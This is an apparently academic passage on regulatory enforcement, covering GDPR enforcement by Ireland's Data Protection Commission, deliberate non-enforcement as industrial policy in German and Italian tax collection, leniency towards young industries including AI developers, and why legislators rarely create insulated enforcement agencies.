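The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She thinks a jurisdiction's rules spread abroad when it has a large market, the capacity to regulate and the will to be strict. The rules must also target something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, and firms must find it cheaper to follow one standard worldwide than to make a separate version for each market. If any of these conditions is missing, a firm may comply in Europe and carry on as before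 elsewhere.

Both arguments assume that someone enforces the original rule. A law can apply to every firm that sells in a market but leave enforcement to the government where the firm has its office. Governments can then still compete for firms by enforcing the law less strictly.

### Ireland and the technology companies

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018 and covers companies that serve people in the EU even if they are based outside it. The data protection authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads the cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, TikTok and many others have their European bases in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission usually takes the lead. The Commission had been the lead authority for 87 percent of 1,853 cross-border complaints since the GDPR began, according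 to Cooper in *Ireland imposes half of all EU GDPR fines in 2024*.

Ireland fits the theory's conditions well. A company can move a European head office more easily than a factory. The gains from hosting one are local. The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) reports a corporation tax charge of €478 million at Meta's Irish arm for the previous year. Most of the people whom weak enforcement would harm live elsewhere, since Ireland has little more than 1 percent of the EU's population.

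Many critics saw the Commission's early record as lenient. Its first fine on a large platform came more than two years after the GDPR took effect, and Twitter paid only €450,000. Much larger fines followed, including €405 million over Instagram in 2022, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. In 2024 Ireland imposed €652 million in fines, more than half of the European total. By September 2026 the Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent.

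Most of that gap comes from appeals, a delay the Commission does not control. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before it is payable, and The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reports legal challenges to 13 of 15 decisions.

The Data Protection Commission has more control over the length of its investigations. Consumer groups complained about Google's location tracking in November 2018. The Commission opened an inquiry in February 2020 and fined Google €403 million in September 2026, almost eight years after the complaints. In Eastern Eye's *Google fined €403m over location tracking after six-year privacy investigation*, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC says that "late enforcement can be as harmful as no enforcement at all", while Google says it changed the policies long ago. The Commission also began an inquiry into the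 dating service Tinder in early 2020 and fined its operator €11 million in November 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

Delay weakens deterrence even if the company eventually pays in full. A firm that discounts future costs by 8 percent a year values a €403 million fine due twelve years after the breach at about €160 million. However, Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for data protection fines, which suggests it does not expect to escape them.

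The Commission's defence rests on its output and on the need for decisions that survive in court. Helen Dixon, the former commissioner, long argued that critics underrated the procedural steps a large case requires. The law firm Arthur Cox, citing the Commission's report for 2025, says the Commission finished four large inquiries that year and concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 43 percent more than in 2024. Companies do contest its procedures. One user's complaint in July 2018 about access to his Facebook data led to a proposed fine of €360–430 million, and Meta sued, arguing that the Commission could not turn a single complaint into a system-wide case. Dr. Web's *Meta vs. DPC* reports that the Irish High Court rejected every part of the claim in a 98-page judgment.

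Competition for firms explains Ireland's slow start on enforcement better than it explains the later fines. Ireland would have lost just as much if Meta had left in 2023 as in 2019. Enforcement increased partly because long investigations ended and partly because other countries applied pressure. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, instructed the Irish authority to impose the €1.2 billion fine, so that fine is poor evidence of Irish strictness.

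A country that hosts a company may still fine it heavily. The Netherlands, where Uber has its main European establishment, fined it €290 million in 2024 and later nearly €825 million, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Ireland had a strong motive for leniency and a slow record, but this does not show that the motive caused the slowness, because a small authority facing some of the world's richest litigants might have been slow anyway.

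### The fear of driving AI elsewhere

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security and written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. He considers this rational for small jurisdictions, which have to take their rules from others anyway. No major jurisdiction has banned research into general AI, which he attributes to doubts that the threat is immediate or to fear that a ban would only move the research. He thinks interest in regulating AI is weakest among those with the most leverage over it and strongest among those with the least.

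Chesterman writes that the EU and China are exceptions because they are large enough or single-minded enough to impose tough controls. China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 cut the value of their shares by trillions of dollars. He doubts that the US or the EU would accept such a loss.

Industry groups encourage the fear. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* warns that if American policymakers copy the EU's approach, "capital and talent will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions". The conflict over US state AI laws involves the same worry. But a firm gains from making this threat whether or not it would leave, so a government can learn very little about *m* from the threat alone.

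*m* is probably smaller for frontier AI developers than they suggest. Their researchers cluster in a few cities, and many would not follow an employer abroad. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and data centres need chips, electricity and years of construction. American export controls on advanced chips also limit where a developer could go. Most importantly, a developer that moves still wants the customers it left behind, and it must follow any rule that is a condition of selling to them.

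These obstacles do more to stop companies from leaving than to stop them from expanding elsewhere. A company that keeps its headquarters in place can still build its next data centre in another country. It can also hold back a product. Technology companies have launched several AI features later in the EU than elsewhere and blamed EU rules for the delay. A small country without a leading developer has little to lose from departures but may fear losing access to products. A minister who believes a threat to move will respond to it even if no company would have moved.

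### Remedies and their free riders

The usual remedy is a minimum standard that binds every jurisdiction. This stops governments from competing by setting standards below the minimum, but they can still compete by enforcing it weakly. Each state gains if the others enforce the minimum while it does not, and the American pollution studies found competition under such standards.

Governments can instead give enforcement to a central body. *Google fined €890 million for DMA breaches* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the European Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. No host country had to lead the case. But a central enforcer needs money and political support from its members, and each member would like it to be strict with other countries' firms, gentle with its own, and funded by someone else. Members may also keep much of the work for themselves. The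 AI Act leaves many duties to national authorities, and governments were late to appoint some of them. The EU as a whole may also relax enforcement because it still fears competition from the United States or China.

Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the agency that monitors nuclear energy. He concedes that AI is far harder to define than nuclear material, and that governments created the nuclear agency with Hiroshima and Nagasaki in recent memory. A country that stayed outside could also offer firms a refuge from the agency's rules. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect harmonisation to come, if at all, through clubs of countries with similar interests. Without harmonisation, governments have to choose between letting firms exploit the differences between their rules and imposing a patchwork of separate rules on every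 firm that sells to their residents.

Mutual monitoring asks less of governments, because they keep their own enforcers and watch each other. It can work if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose that A and B from the table both stay strict as long as the other does, and turn lax for good once they catch the other relaxing. A country that relaxes gets 4 a year until its rival notices and 2 a year afterwards, instead of a steady 3. Let *d* be the value that a government puts on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now, and *k* the number of years before the rival notices. Staying strict is the better choice if

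*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/2.

*d* only has to be 0.5 if the rival notices after one year, but about 0.91 if it takes seven. That may require more patience than a minister has when the next election is in four years. Faster detection requires somebody to study another country's inspections and case files. The authority that does this pays for the staff and risks a quarrel with a neighbour, while every other country shares the benefit, so each authority would rather leave the job to another.

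## Leniency as a deliberate way to help an industry grow

A government that wants an industry to grow may find lenient enforcement a convenient way to help, even if no firm has lobbied for it and no other country is competing for the industry's factories. Under-enforcement is then a form of industrial policy, alongside grants, cheap loans and tariffs. *Governing through non-enforcement* (Dewey and Di Carlo, 2022) argues in detail that governments in rich democracies sometimes weaken enforcement deliberately to shape markets, and that researchers have missed this because they assume governments want economic rules enforced.

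### Leniency in place of a subsidy

A firm that escapes a costly rule has lower costs than a competitor that obeys it. It can keep the difference as profit, or cut its prices and take the competitor's customers. Dewey and Di Carlo therefore treat non-enforcement as equivalent to a subsidy. The safety duty described earlier costs five firms 20 million a year each and is worth 200 million a year to the public. Leaving it unenforced helps the firms as much as an annual grant of 100 million would. The grant would cost taxpayers 100 million a year, which is less than the 200 million in safety that the public loses without enforcement. Unlike the lost safety, though, the grant would appear in the budget.

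Leniency can also get around legal limits. EU state aid rules restrict the help governments may give to chosen firms, and since the 1970s they have left less and less room for open industrial policy. A competitor can challenge a grant to a named firm, but would struggle to challenge a decision to hire fewer inspectors. Officials can still target the benefit by inspecting one region, industry or size of firm less than others. This targeting is imperfect because leniency helps only firms able to break the rule. For example, a small shop can hide sales from the tax collector more easily than a large company with audited accounts. In principle, officials can also end the leniency without repealing anything.

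Dewey and Di Carlo use "forbearance" roughly as Holland does, to mean leniency that officials choose and could reverse. They expect governments to use it in two situations. In the first, a government wants to help a large group of producers but has no legal power to do so openly. In the second, it has lawful alternatives, but the structure of the economy makes leniency more effective. Leniency is likely to be more effective when many firms can benefit quickly and other policies are unworkable or slow to take effect. If they are right, a government that can subsidise an industry freely should have less need to under-enforce.

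### Tax collection in Germany and Italy

Dewey and Di Carlo studied taxes because they are among the largest costs a firm bears. They chose Germany and Italy because the two states differ so much in capacity. On the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness for 2017, Germany scored 1.72 and Italy 0.50. They found non-enforcement in both countries, whereas Germany should have had very little if weak capacity were the explanation. Because they picked countries where lax tax enforcement was already well known, the comparison can show that a capable state sometimes holds back, but not how often.

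Tax agencies in both countries have some independence, so ministers cannot simply order them to drop cases. Dewey and Di Carlo identify three less direct techniques.

| Technique | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sabotage | Writes unclear rules or weak penalties, or reverses measures that were working | Italy cut its limit on cash payments to €1,000 in 2012, which made untaxed sales harder to hide, then raised it to €3,000 in 2016 |
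| Organisational sabotage | Keeps the enforcer short of staff or money, or reduces its independence | Bavaria had about 1,790 tax auditors in 2011, against a calculated need of 2,200 |
| Shirking | Delays reforms that it knows the system needs | Italy set up a commission on tax evasion in 1947 but did not reform its tax system until the early 1970s |

In Germany the federal parliament sets most taxes, but the states collect them. A state government that wants to attract business cannot offer a lower rate, but it can audit less. Teams of federal and state officials regularly calculate how many staff the tax offices need. Bavaria's shortfall of auditors grew from 11 percent of that number in 2006 to 19 percent in 2011, and its shortfall of tax investigators grew from 8 to 20 percent. By 2010 a small Bavarian business could expect an audit about every 37 years, although the recommended maximum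 was 20. Large companies could expect one every five years instead of the recommended four. A former member of the German parliament's finance committee told Dewey and Di Carlo that the Bavarians refused to take part when experts invited the states to discuss reform.

These figures may instead reflect how German states share tax revenue. A state that collects more loses transfers from the others or pays more to them. By one estimate, an extra €100 of wage tax leaves the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein only about €9 better off. The president of Germany's federal audit office wrote in 2006 that, for this reason, some states seemed to think more auditors were not worth hiring. A finance minister who reasons this way is saving money rather than promoting industry, and both motives are strongest in rich states such as Bavaria.

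Other accounts of German enforcement give deliberate leniency a smaller role. Stanford CASI's *Germany's CumEx and CumCum financial scandals reveal how democratic institutions fail* blames fragmented oversight and corporate influence for share-trading schemes, one of which cost an estimated €28 billion in tax before the authorities acted against it in 2016. Dewey and Di Carlo admit that intent is hard to prove, but infer it from Germany's general administrative competence, well-known estimates of the lost revenue, and warnings that auditors and unions had repeated since 1998. This is good evidence that state governments knowingly left the understaffing in place, but weaker evidence that they did so to attract firms.

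The Italian government tolerated tax evasion for a different reason, to keep small and medium-sized firms from closing. These firms provide 80 percent of Italian employment, and 95 percent of them have fewer than ten workers. Many would close if they paid their taxes in full, especially in the south, where there was little industry for an ordinary industrial policy to support. A former deputy finance minister spoke openly of evasion for survival. When Italy reformed its taxes, the number of income declarations rose from 4.8 million to 22.75 million, far more than the tax administration could check. Inspectors examined 1.5 percent of eligible taxpayers in 1981. Yearly inspections of small firms and the self-employed fell from about 244,000 in 2009 to 140,000 in 2018.

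The same small firms were also an important source of votes for the governing parties, so the economic motive is hard to separate from the electoral one. Dewey and Di Carlo think the two reinforced each other. Some of their Italian evidence is not under-enforcement as usually defined, because it involves open changes to the law, such as a higher cash limit and the more than 80 tax amnesties in Italy's history.

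Dewey and Di Carlo expect the same logic to apply to labour, safety and environmental rules. In one respect, leniency on these rules should tempt governments more than leniency on taxes, because unpaid taxes reduce government revenue, while a skipped safety test costs the treasury nothing until there is an accident. But a skipped test can kill people, and a minister might then have to explain why nobody inspected the plant.

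Officials can be deliberately lenient for reasons other than industrial policy. Tax Notes (2022) quotes research by Kelemen and Pavone on the European Commission, which is responsible for making member states follow EU law. The Commission's leaders worried that vigorous enforcement was antagonising national governments, so they eased off to protect support for the EU. An argument that leniency was industrial policy therefore has to show both that officials chose it and that they did so to help the industry.

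### Anticipating how business will react

Governments may also be lenient because they fear what firms will do otherwise. The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument in "The Market as Prison", an essay that Ferguson and Rogers reprint in *The Political Economy*. In a market economy, business people organise most of the work and investment. A government can't order a firm to build a factory the way it orders its own officials, so it has to induce the firm to build one. If a new rule lowers expected profits, some firms will invest and hire less. Voters then punish the politicians in office, since they cannot vote out the managers. Politicians who understand this avoid such rules, or drop them at the first sign of economic trouble.

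This does not require anyone to make a threat. A manager who cancels an expansion because she expects stricter rules is only being prudent. Lindblom gave the example of a chemical plant in his own town that gave off a foul smell and irritated people's eyes. The town and the state were reluctant to stop the pollution in case the plant moved away. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he called the result the privileged position of business. In a passage quoted in Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, he wrote that an official who grants business this position "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

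The plant's possible move resembles regulatory competition, but Lindblom's argument also applies to firms with nowhere else to go, because they can keep their money in the bank instead of investing it. Governments would therefore face this problem even if every country enforced the same rules equally strictly.

Lindblom wrote mainly about reforms that governments never make, but his argument also applies to enforcement. Firms respond to the costs they expect, and a rule that nobody enforces adds little to those costs. Lenient enforcement can therefore protect investment even when the law is strict.

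The argument's weakness is that business often loses. Mitchell's *Conspicuous Corporation* examines failures of business lobbying in the United States and Britain and the conditions under which business power breaks down. Lindblom himself thought that firms exaggerate, and that the car maker Chrysler was almost certainly wrong to blame environmental rules for its financial troubles. He also noted that governments sometimes attach new benefits to a rule, such as tax breaks, so that firms keep investing. A government that can afford such benefits does not have to choose between the rule and the jobs.

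Blokland applies Lindblom's argument to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. The factory was expected to create 12,000 jobs at first and perhaps 40,000 eventually. The state's premier and economy minister courted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in person, and Tesla built the plant on provisional permits while environmental checks and objections continued. But officials still made Tesla wait for the final permit, so production, planned for July 2021, could not begin that year, and the plant opened in March 2022.

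### The case for leniency towards a young industry

Leniency may also be the right policy. Legislators who regulate a new technology have to guess which hazards will matter, and strictly enforcing a bad guess makes firms spend money on the wrong precautions. Strict enforcement can also make the mistake permanent. Firms that have built laboratories and trained staff for a particular test have a reason to defend it, especially since newcomers will have to pay for it too.

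Heavy compliance costs also favour large firms, as in Peltzman's example of drug approval. A test that costs 2 million takes 0.2 percent of annual revenue from a firm that earns 1 billion, but 20 percent from one that earns 10 million. The firms best able to pay are not necessarily the safest. Some regulators prefer cooperative enforcement anyway, including Swedish agencies, according to SGI's *To what extent is government enforcing regulations in an effective and unbiased way*.

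Leniency could also give a new industry time to learn. In *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, Juhász and Lane (2024) set out the classic infant-industry argument for protecting new industries from imports. A new industry's costs are high at first and fall with experience, but it may never get that experience if it has to compete with established foreign producers from the start. A temporary tariff lets it survive until it can compete. Temporary leniency could do the same by sparing firms the cost of compliance when they can least afford it.

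Regulatory delay also harms people. If a new medical device would save 500 lives a year and strict review delays it by two years, about 1,000 people die whom the device would have saved. They are as hard to identify as those saved by a safety rule, and as unlikely to organise.

An example shows how strong this case can be. Suppose enforcing a rule costs an industry 100 million a year and prevents all the harm the rule addresses. There is a 90 percent chance that this harm is only 20 million a year, in which case the rule is not worth enforcing, and a 10 percent chance that it is 1,000 million. After a year, officials learn which figure is correct. The table gives the expected cost of compliance and harm together over ten years.

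| Policy | Expected cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| Strict for ten years | 1,000 |
| Lenient for ten years | 1,180 |
| Lenient for one year, then whatever the evidence supports | 370 |
| Strict for one year, then whatever the evidence supports | 352 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from responding to the evidence. Starting strict is slightly better here, but only if officials learn as much in a strict year as in a lenient one, which depends on the rule. Officials can learn about the harm by enforcing a rule that requires tests and accident reports, but they learn very little from enforcing one that keeps a product off the market. In that case, a lenient start may be the only way to find out how harmful the product is. Officials who start strict may also be slow to relax a rule that turns out to be pointless.

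### Whether officials tighten in time

The 370 million assumes that officials will certainly tighten if the harm turns out to be large. Let *q* be the chance that they do. The expected cost of a lenient start is then

1,180 − 810*q*

million, which is below the 1,000 million cost of permanent strictness whenever *q* is above about 22 percent. That is a low bar, so a defender of leniency does not need to trust officials very much. But the result depends on the assumed numbers and on the evidence arriving after only one year.

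*q* probably falls as the industry grows. An industry that expands by 40 percent a year is almost four times as large after four years. It then employs more people and has more money for lobbying, and the loss of jobs and investment that Lindblom described would be larger. In Italy, after decades of tolerance, many small firms depend on not paying their taxes in full, so the government cannot start collecting the full amount without forcing businesses to close. A former finance minister told Dewey and Di Carlo that a typical owner who earned €2,500 a month would keep only €1,000 to €1,500 if he paid properly.

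John Stuart Mill supported temporary tariffs for new industries in 1848. Twenty years later, as Juhász and Lane recount, he wrote that such protection creates private interests which combine to make it permanent, and that an annual grant from the treasury would be safer. His reasoning also counts against leniency, which, unlike an annual grant, continues without parliament having to renew it.

Firms that expect the help to last may also fail to prepare for its end. Juhász and Lane note that an industry may then invest too little in reducing its costs. The problem may be worse for safety rules, because the learning argument depends on firms practising what they need to learn. A manufacturer that never runs a safety test won't get better at testing, even if it gets better at making its product.

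Still, governments sometimes withdraw their support. Taiwan ended its temporary protection of video recorder makers when they failed to become internationally competitive. China has alternated leniency with crackdowns on its technology companies. Elsewhere, governments often tighten regulation after a disaster, as the United States did with its drug laws of 1938 and 1962. A large industry can also afford precautions that would have bankrupted it earlier. So *q* is not zero, but governments can easily make and break a promise to tighten later, which is one reason to insulate the agency that has to keep it from political pressure.

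The case for leniency is weakest where harm is irreversible. In a variant of the example, one lenient year causes 1,000 million of harm in each of the ten years if the danger is real, whatever officials do afterwards. The expected cost of a lenient start is then at least 1,180 million, even if *q* is 1, so permanent strictness is better. Persistent pollution can be irreversible in this way. So can releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

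Selective leniency also distorts competition within the industry. Suppose two firms each make the same product for 95, and obeying a safety rule adds 5. If inspectors visit only one firm, the other can ignore the rule and profit at a price of 98, while the inspected firm loses money at that price. The uninspected firm survives, though it may not be the better producer. Dewey and Di Carlo make a similar point about Italy, where lax tax collection kept less productive firms in business. Leniency meant to help a young industry can therefore protect particular firms from newcomers.

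### Leniency with conditions

Governments can reduce these problems by helping only firms that do something in return. Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2025), in *Regulating via Conditionality*, call this conditionality and examine it in subsidies, loans and tax breaks. A government can set conditions that a firm must meet before receiving support, or it can monitor the firm afterwards and threaten sanctions. The conditions may be fixed and easy to check, such as a number of jobs or a volume of exports, or officials may be able to adjust them as circumstances change. Either way, the government must be able to withdraw support from a firm that doesn't meet them. Bulfone and colleagues argue that support without conditions amounts to corporate welfare. They also warn against judging firms mainly by their profits, which firms would pursue anyway.

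Prosecutors already offer leniency on similar terms. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory State in Prosecutorial Dress* (2026) describes a US Justice Department policy that rewards companies for reporting their own misconduct. The company must prove that it came forward reasonably promptly and before an investigation was imminent. It must also disclose all relevant facts that are not legally privileged, identify the people responsible however senior they are, and correct the underlying causes. The policy is meant to uncover wrongdoing rather than help an industry grow, but it shows that leniency can help an enforcer learn more.

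A government could apply the same idea to a safety rule. It might suspend fines for small firms for two years, provided that they report every accident, admit inspectors, and stay below a certain number of customers. The reports would provide the evidence needed to justify leniency, and the cap on customers would limit the harm in the meantime. If the suspension ended automatically, officials would have to justify extending it, whereas ordinary leniency continues by default. These conditions would reduce the damage from misjudging a reversible harm, but they would not make an irreversible one acceptable.

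Attaching conditions to leniency also removes much of its appeal to governments. Voters, competitors and courts can see a published suspension with named conditions, and it looks much more like a subsidy than a quiet shortage of inspectors does. Enforcing the conditions also requires staff to read accident reports, visit firms and fine those that broke the terms, so a government that has kept its inspectorate understaffed will have trouble running the scheme.

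## Why legislators rarely create insulated enforcement agencies

A government that enforces rules leniently while an industry is young will find it harder to be strict once the industry has grown, so firms have reason to doubt any promise to tighten enforcement later. Legislators could solve this commitment problem by giving enforcement to an insulated agency. Research on how agencies are designed suggests several reasons why they seldom do so fully.

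### Why firms doubt the promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can run into this problem even if everyone agrees on its goals and it knows exactly what its policies will do. In one example, it is best if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will build no dams, but people expect it to change its mind, so they build houses and the government then builds the dams.

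The problem arises even though the government considers the whole future each time it decides, because nothing makes future officials take account of how people's expectations of them affect decisions today. It does not require a greedy ruler or conflicting interests. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it can arise even in a society of identical households.

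A safety rule can fail in the same way. Suppose a law requires every factory in a new industry to have a safety system, which inspectors can test only when the factory is running. Installing the system during construction costs the industry 1 and averts harm worth 3. Adding it after the industry has grown means closing finished factories for months, which costs 5. The government wants the industry to grow, so it counts the industry's costs as its own.

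| What happens | Cost | Harm averted | Net gain to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms install the system at the start | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Firms leave it out and the government enforces | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Firms leave it out and the government waives the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If firms leave the system out, the government gets −2 from enforcing the rule and 0 from waiving it, so it waives the rule. Firms can predict this before they build, so they leave the system out. The government ends up with 0, although it would have gained 2 if firms had believed it would enforce the rule.

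An insulated agency whose only job is to apply the rule would enforce it even at a net loss of 2. Firms would expect this and install the system, so the agency would never have to close a factory. Enforcement does not have to be certain. If *r* is the chance that the agency will enforce, a firm that leaves the system out expects to pay 5*r* later instead of 1 now, so it complies whenever *r* is above 20 percent. Approving factories before construction would also work, since the rule would be enforced while compliance is still cheap, but only if inspectors can judge the hazard from the plans.

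An insulated agency appeals only to a government that wants to avert the harm. Suppose ministers count only a fraction *s* of the harm, because much of it will fall on foreigners or arrive after they leave office. The agency is then worth 3*s* − 1 to them, which is negative if *s* is below a third. Such ministers do not have a commitment problem, because they do not want firms to believe the promise, but they may still want to pass the rule. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of the field, lists claiming credit, avoiding blame and helping constituents among the aims legislators may have when they design an agency. A strict rule with a weak enforcer can serve all three, partly because the agency takes the blame for an accident.

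Ministers who care about the harm may still hesitate to create an insulated agency, because it would go on enforcing a rule that turned out to be useless. If *w* is the chance that the system averts nothing, the agency's expected value is 3(1 − *w*) − 1, which stays positive until *w* reaches two-thirds, so a government would need serious doubts about this rule to reject the agency on these grounds. If the rule averted harm of only 1.5, a one-in-three chance that it was useless would be enough to reject the agency.

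### How opponents help design the agency

The political scientist Terry Moe offered a different explanation of weak agencies in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on the essay, quotes him: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Moe starts from interest groups because he thinks legislators mostly follow them on how to structure agencies.

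A group that wins a new programme wants a capable agency with room to do its job, but it usually has to compromise with opponents to get the law passed. Opponents who cannot stop the programme can still bargain over its structure. They ask for appointments that politicians control, rights to appeal and delay, and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions with formal assessments of their consequences. These demands can sound like ordinary good government, but each gives firms a way to slow the agency down.

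Moe's examples include the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety. He argued that business managed to fragment its structure. The 1970 law put inspection in the Labor Department, research in the health department and appeals in a separate commission. The unions had wanted the programme but feared what a hostile government might do with it, so they too burdened the agency, with awkward mechanisms to force it to act.

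The unions' behaviour illustrates the other half of Moe's argument, that political winners fear their successors. An agency with wide discretion would serve whoever wins the next election, so the current winners write detailed rules, limit the number of political appointees and rely on professionals who will resist interference. They do this even where they would never choose such a structure for efficiency. A minister cannot easily tell inspectors to ignore a statutory checklist, but inspectors who must follow one may be unable to pursue a hazard it omits.

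Insulating an agency protects the winners' policy if they lose power, so its value depends on how likely they think that is. Let *h* be the chance that they will still be in power when the agency acts, and *f* the share of their aims that an insulated agency would achieve under any government. If an agency they control achieves all their aims while they govern and none afterwards, they should insulate it only when *f* is greater than *h*. A party with an 80 percent chance of staying in office would therefore reject an insulated agency that achieved 60 percent of the party's aims, while a party with a 30 percent chance would accept it. De Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, criticised earlier accounts for neglecting such differences in the position of a policy's creators. By the same reasoning, a majority that favours the industry and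 expects to lose power has a reason to make lenient enforcement hard for its successors to reverse.

Individual legislators have another reason to keep their influence over an agency. Moe thinks they gain little from supervising general policy, which takes time and skill, and more from intervening for particular constituents. A legislator who can telephone the agency about one factory can do its owner a favour, and insulating the agency would prevent this. But legislators with such influence also get repeated requests for help from both sides, so some may be glad to leave a divisive question to someone else.

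In theory, the people who would gain from a strict agency could pay its opponents to accept it. The safety duty described earlier cost firms 100 million a year and was worth 200 million to the public, so a payment of 150 million would leave both sides better off. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), Moe explains why such deals rarely happen. The two sides would have to identify everyone affected, agree on the amounts and guarantee that the payments would continue after future elections. Without a deal, whoever has the votes decides, and the losers cannot refuse the outcome as they could refuse a bad contract.

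### Procedures and the founders' bargain

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) summarises the argument of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who put more weight on cooperation. They argue that the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the existing one, but each fears that another will change it later without asking. The president is the main concern because he directs the officials. Detailed statutes and compulsory procedures make it harder for anyone to depart from the bargain, so all three can agree to it.

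Procedures also let interested groups alert legislators to problems, so legislators don't have to monitor the agency themselves. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on agency structure, gives two American examples. A 1946 law requires agencies to respond to public comments on proposed rules. A 1969 law requires them to analyse the environmental effects of their policies, and environmental groups can sue if the analysis is inadequate.

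These alarms probably work better for rules than for enforcement, because few people notice when a factory goes uninspected. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. A firm's neighbours can therefore seldom challenge a decision not to fine it, although the firm can appeal against a fine. An agency's enforcement may move away from what its founders agreed even if its rules stay close to it.

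Lewis identifies a problem with both theories. Legislators insulate an agency to protect it from the next majority, but that majority can pass a law removing the protection, so insulation is useful only if it lasts. He tested this on administrative agencies created in the United States between 1946 and 1997. Nearly 60 percent of them had ended, but those with protections against presidential control lasted significantly longer. He attributes this to their staying closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to abolish them.

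According to Lewis, Congress insulates an agency mainly when it disagrees with the current president or expects to disagree with future ones. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate the nation's waterways, saying "Transportation should be no political football". If he had been sure that every president would share his views on transport, he would not have needed the commission.

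Lewis's evidence concerns protection from the president, but an insulated enforcer also needs protection from Congress. Congress can cut an agency's money even if its leaders serve fixed terms and its budget is exempt from the president's review. American legislators thus insulate agencies from the president much more often than from themselves. When a parliamentary majority forms the government, its legislators have no rival in the executive to guard against, at least until they lose an election. Formal protections are also less useful to them, because a new majority can repeal such protections more easily than in the United States.

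### Who asks for an independent regulator

Even so, many parliamentary governments have created independent central banks and regulators of telephones and other utilities. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist cited by Carrigan and Poole, found that countries where fewer people can block a change of policy give their agencies more formal independence. Governments in such countries can easily break their promises, so they have more need of independent agencies to make those promises credible.

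Governments often create independent regulators to make their promises to investors credible. A telephone company has to spend heavily on a network before it earns anything. The government will promise prices that cover the cost, but once the network is built, the company cannot move its cables elsewhere and the government could win votes by forcing prices down. A company that foresees this will not build. Brian Levy, Pablo Spiller and Giandomenico Majone, whose work Carrigan and Poole review, saw independent regulation as a way to reassure such companies that the state would not change the rules arbitrarily. Other studies in the review found that regulated firms invest more when their regulator is independent.

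The telephone company, like the public in the safety game, relies on a promise that the government will later want to break. But the company can refuse to invest until it believes the promise, so a government that wants a network has to give it some assurance. The neighbours of a new factory have no such leverage, because the factory will open whether or not they trust its inspectors. The same government can therefore sensibly create an independent price regulator and leave safety inspections under a minister.

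Central banks fit this account fairly well. Their independence is supposed to stop politicians from creating inflation for short-term gain. But Adam Posen, an economist cited in the review, found that a central bank's actual independence depends more on the financial sector's opposition to inflation than on legal provisions. Banks that oppose inflation are few, rich and well organised, unlike most of the people safety rules protect.

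Some people protected by a rule do have bargaining power. Savers can refuse to buy shares if they expect fraud. The political scientist Marver Bernstein observed in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that registering new shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission tends to increase public confidence in investing. He also thought safety regulators and firms often want the same thing, because no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. He was probably too optimistic about firms that can save money by accepting a small risk. Still, an industry may want a credible enforcer if its customers would notice danger and stop buying. The theory applies best where harm falls on people who are not customers, or appears too late to affect sales.

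Competition authorities are harder to explain, because several countries have given them considerable independence even though they protect scattered consumers. Perhaps this is because they also protect rival firms. Research by Mattia Guidi, also in the review, found that more independent competition agencies in the EU investigate and sanction more cases. This is some of the best evidence that insulation makes an enforcer stricter. But countries that wanted strict enforcement may also have been more willing to grant independence, so independence may not be the whole cause.

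### The case against insulation

An insulated enforcer is harder for voters to control, and some people think that is reason enough not to have one. According to McCubbins, the early American Jeffersonians wanted Congress to write specific statutes that left unelected officials as little discretion as possible, because they thought wide discretion in applying the law amounted to making it. Their objection applies more strongly to a central bank that sets interest rates than to an inspectorate that applies a rule parliament wrote. But an inspectorate that cannot visit every factory has to set priorities, and those priorities are a kind of policy. Majone's answer was to make agencies accountable through procedures, such as giving reasons, answering complaints and submitting to court review, without letting ministers decide cases.

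Insulating an agency from politicians may also deprive it of allies it needs. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Bernstein argued that commissions go through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A young commission is keen to regulate, but as the public and politicians lose interest, it comes to depend on the industry for support. In old age it mostly protects the firms it was supposed to police.

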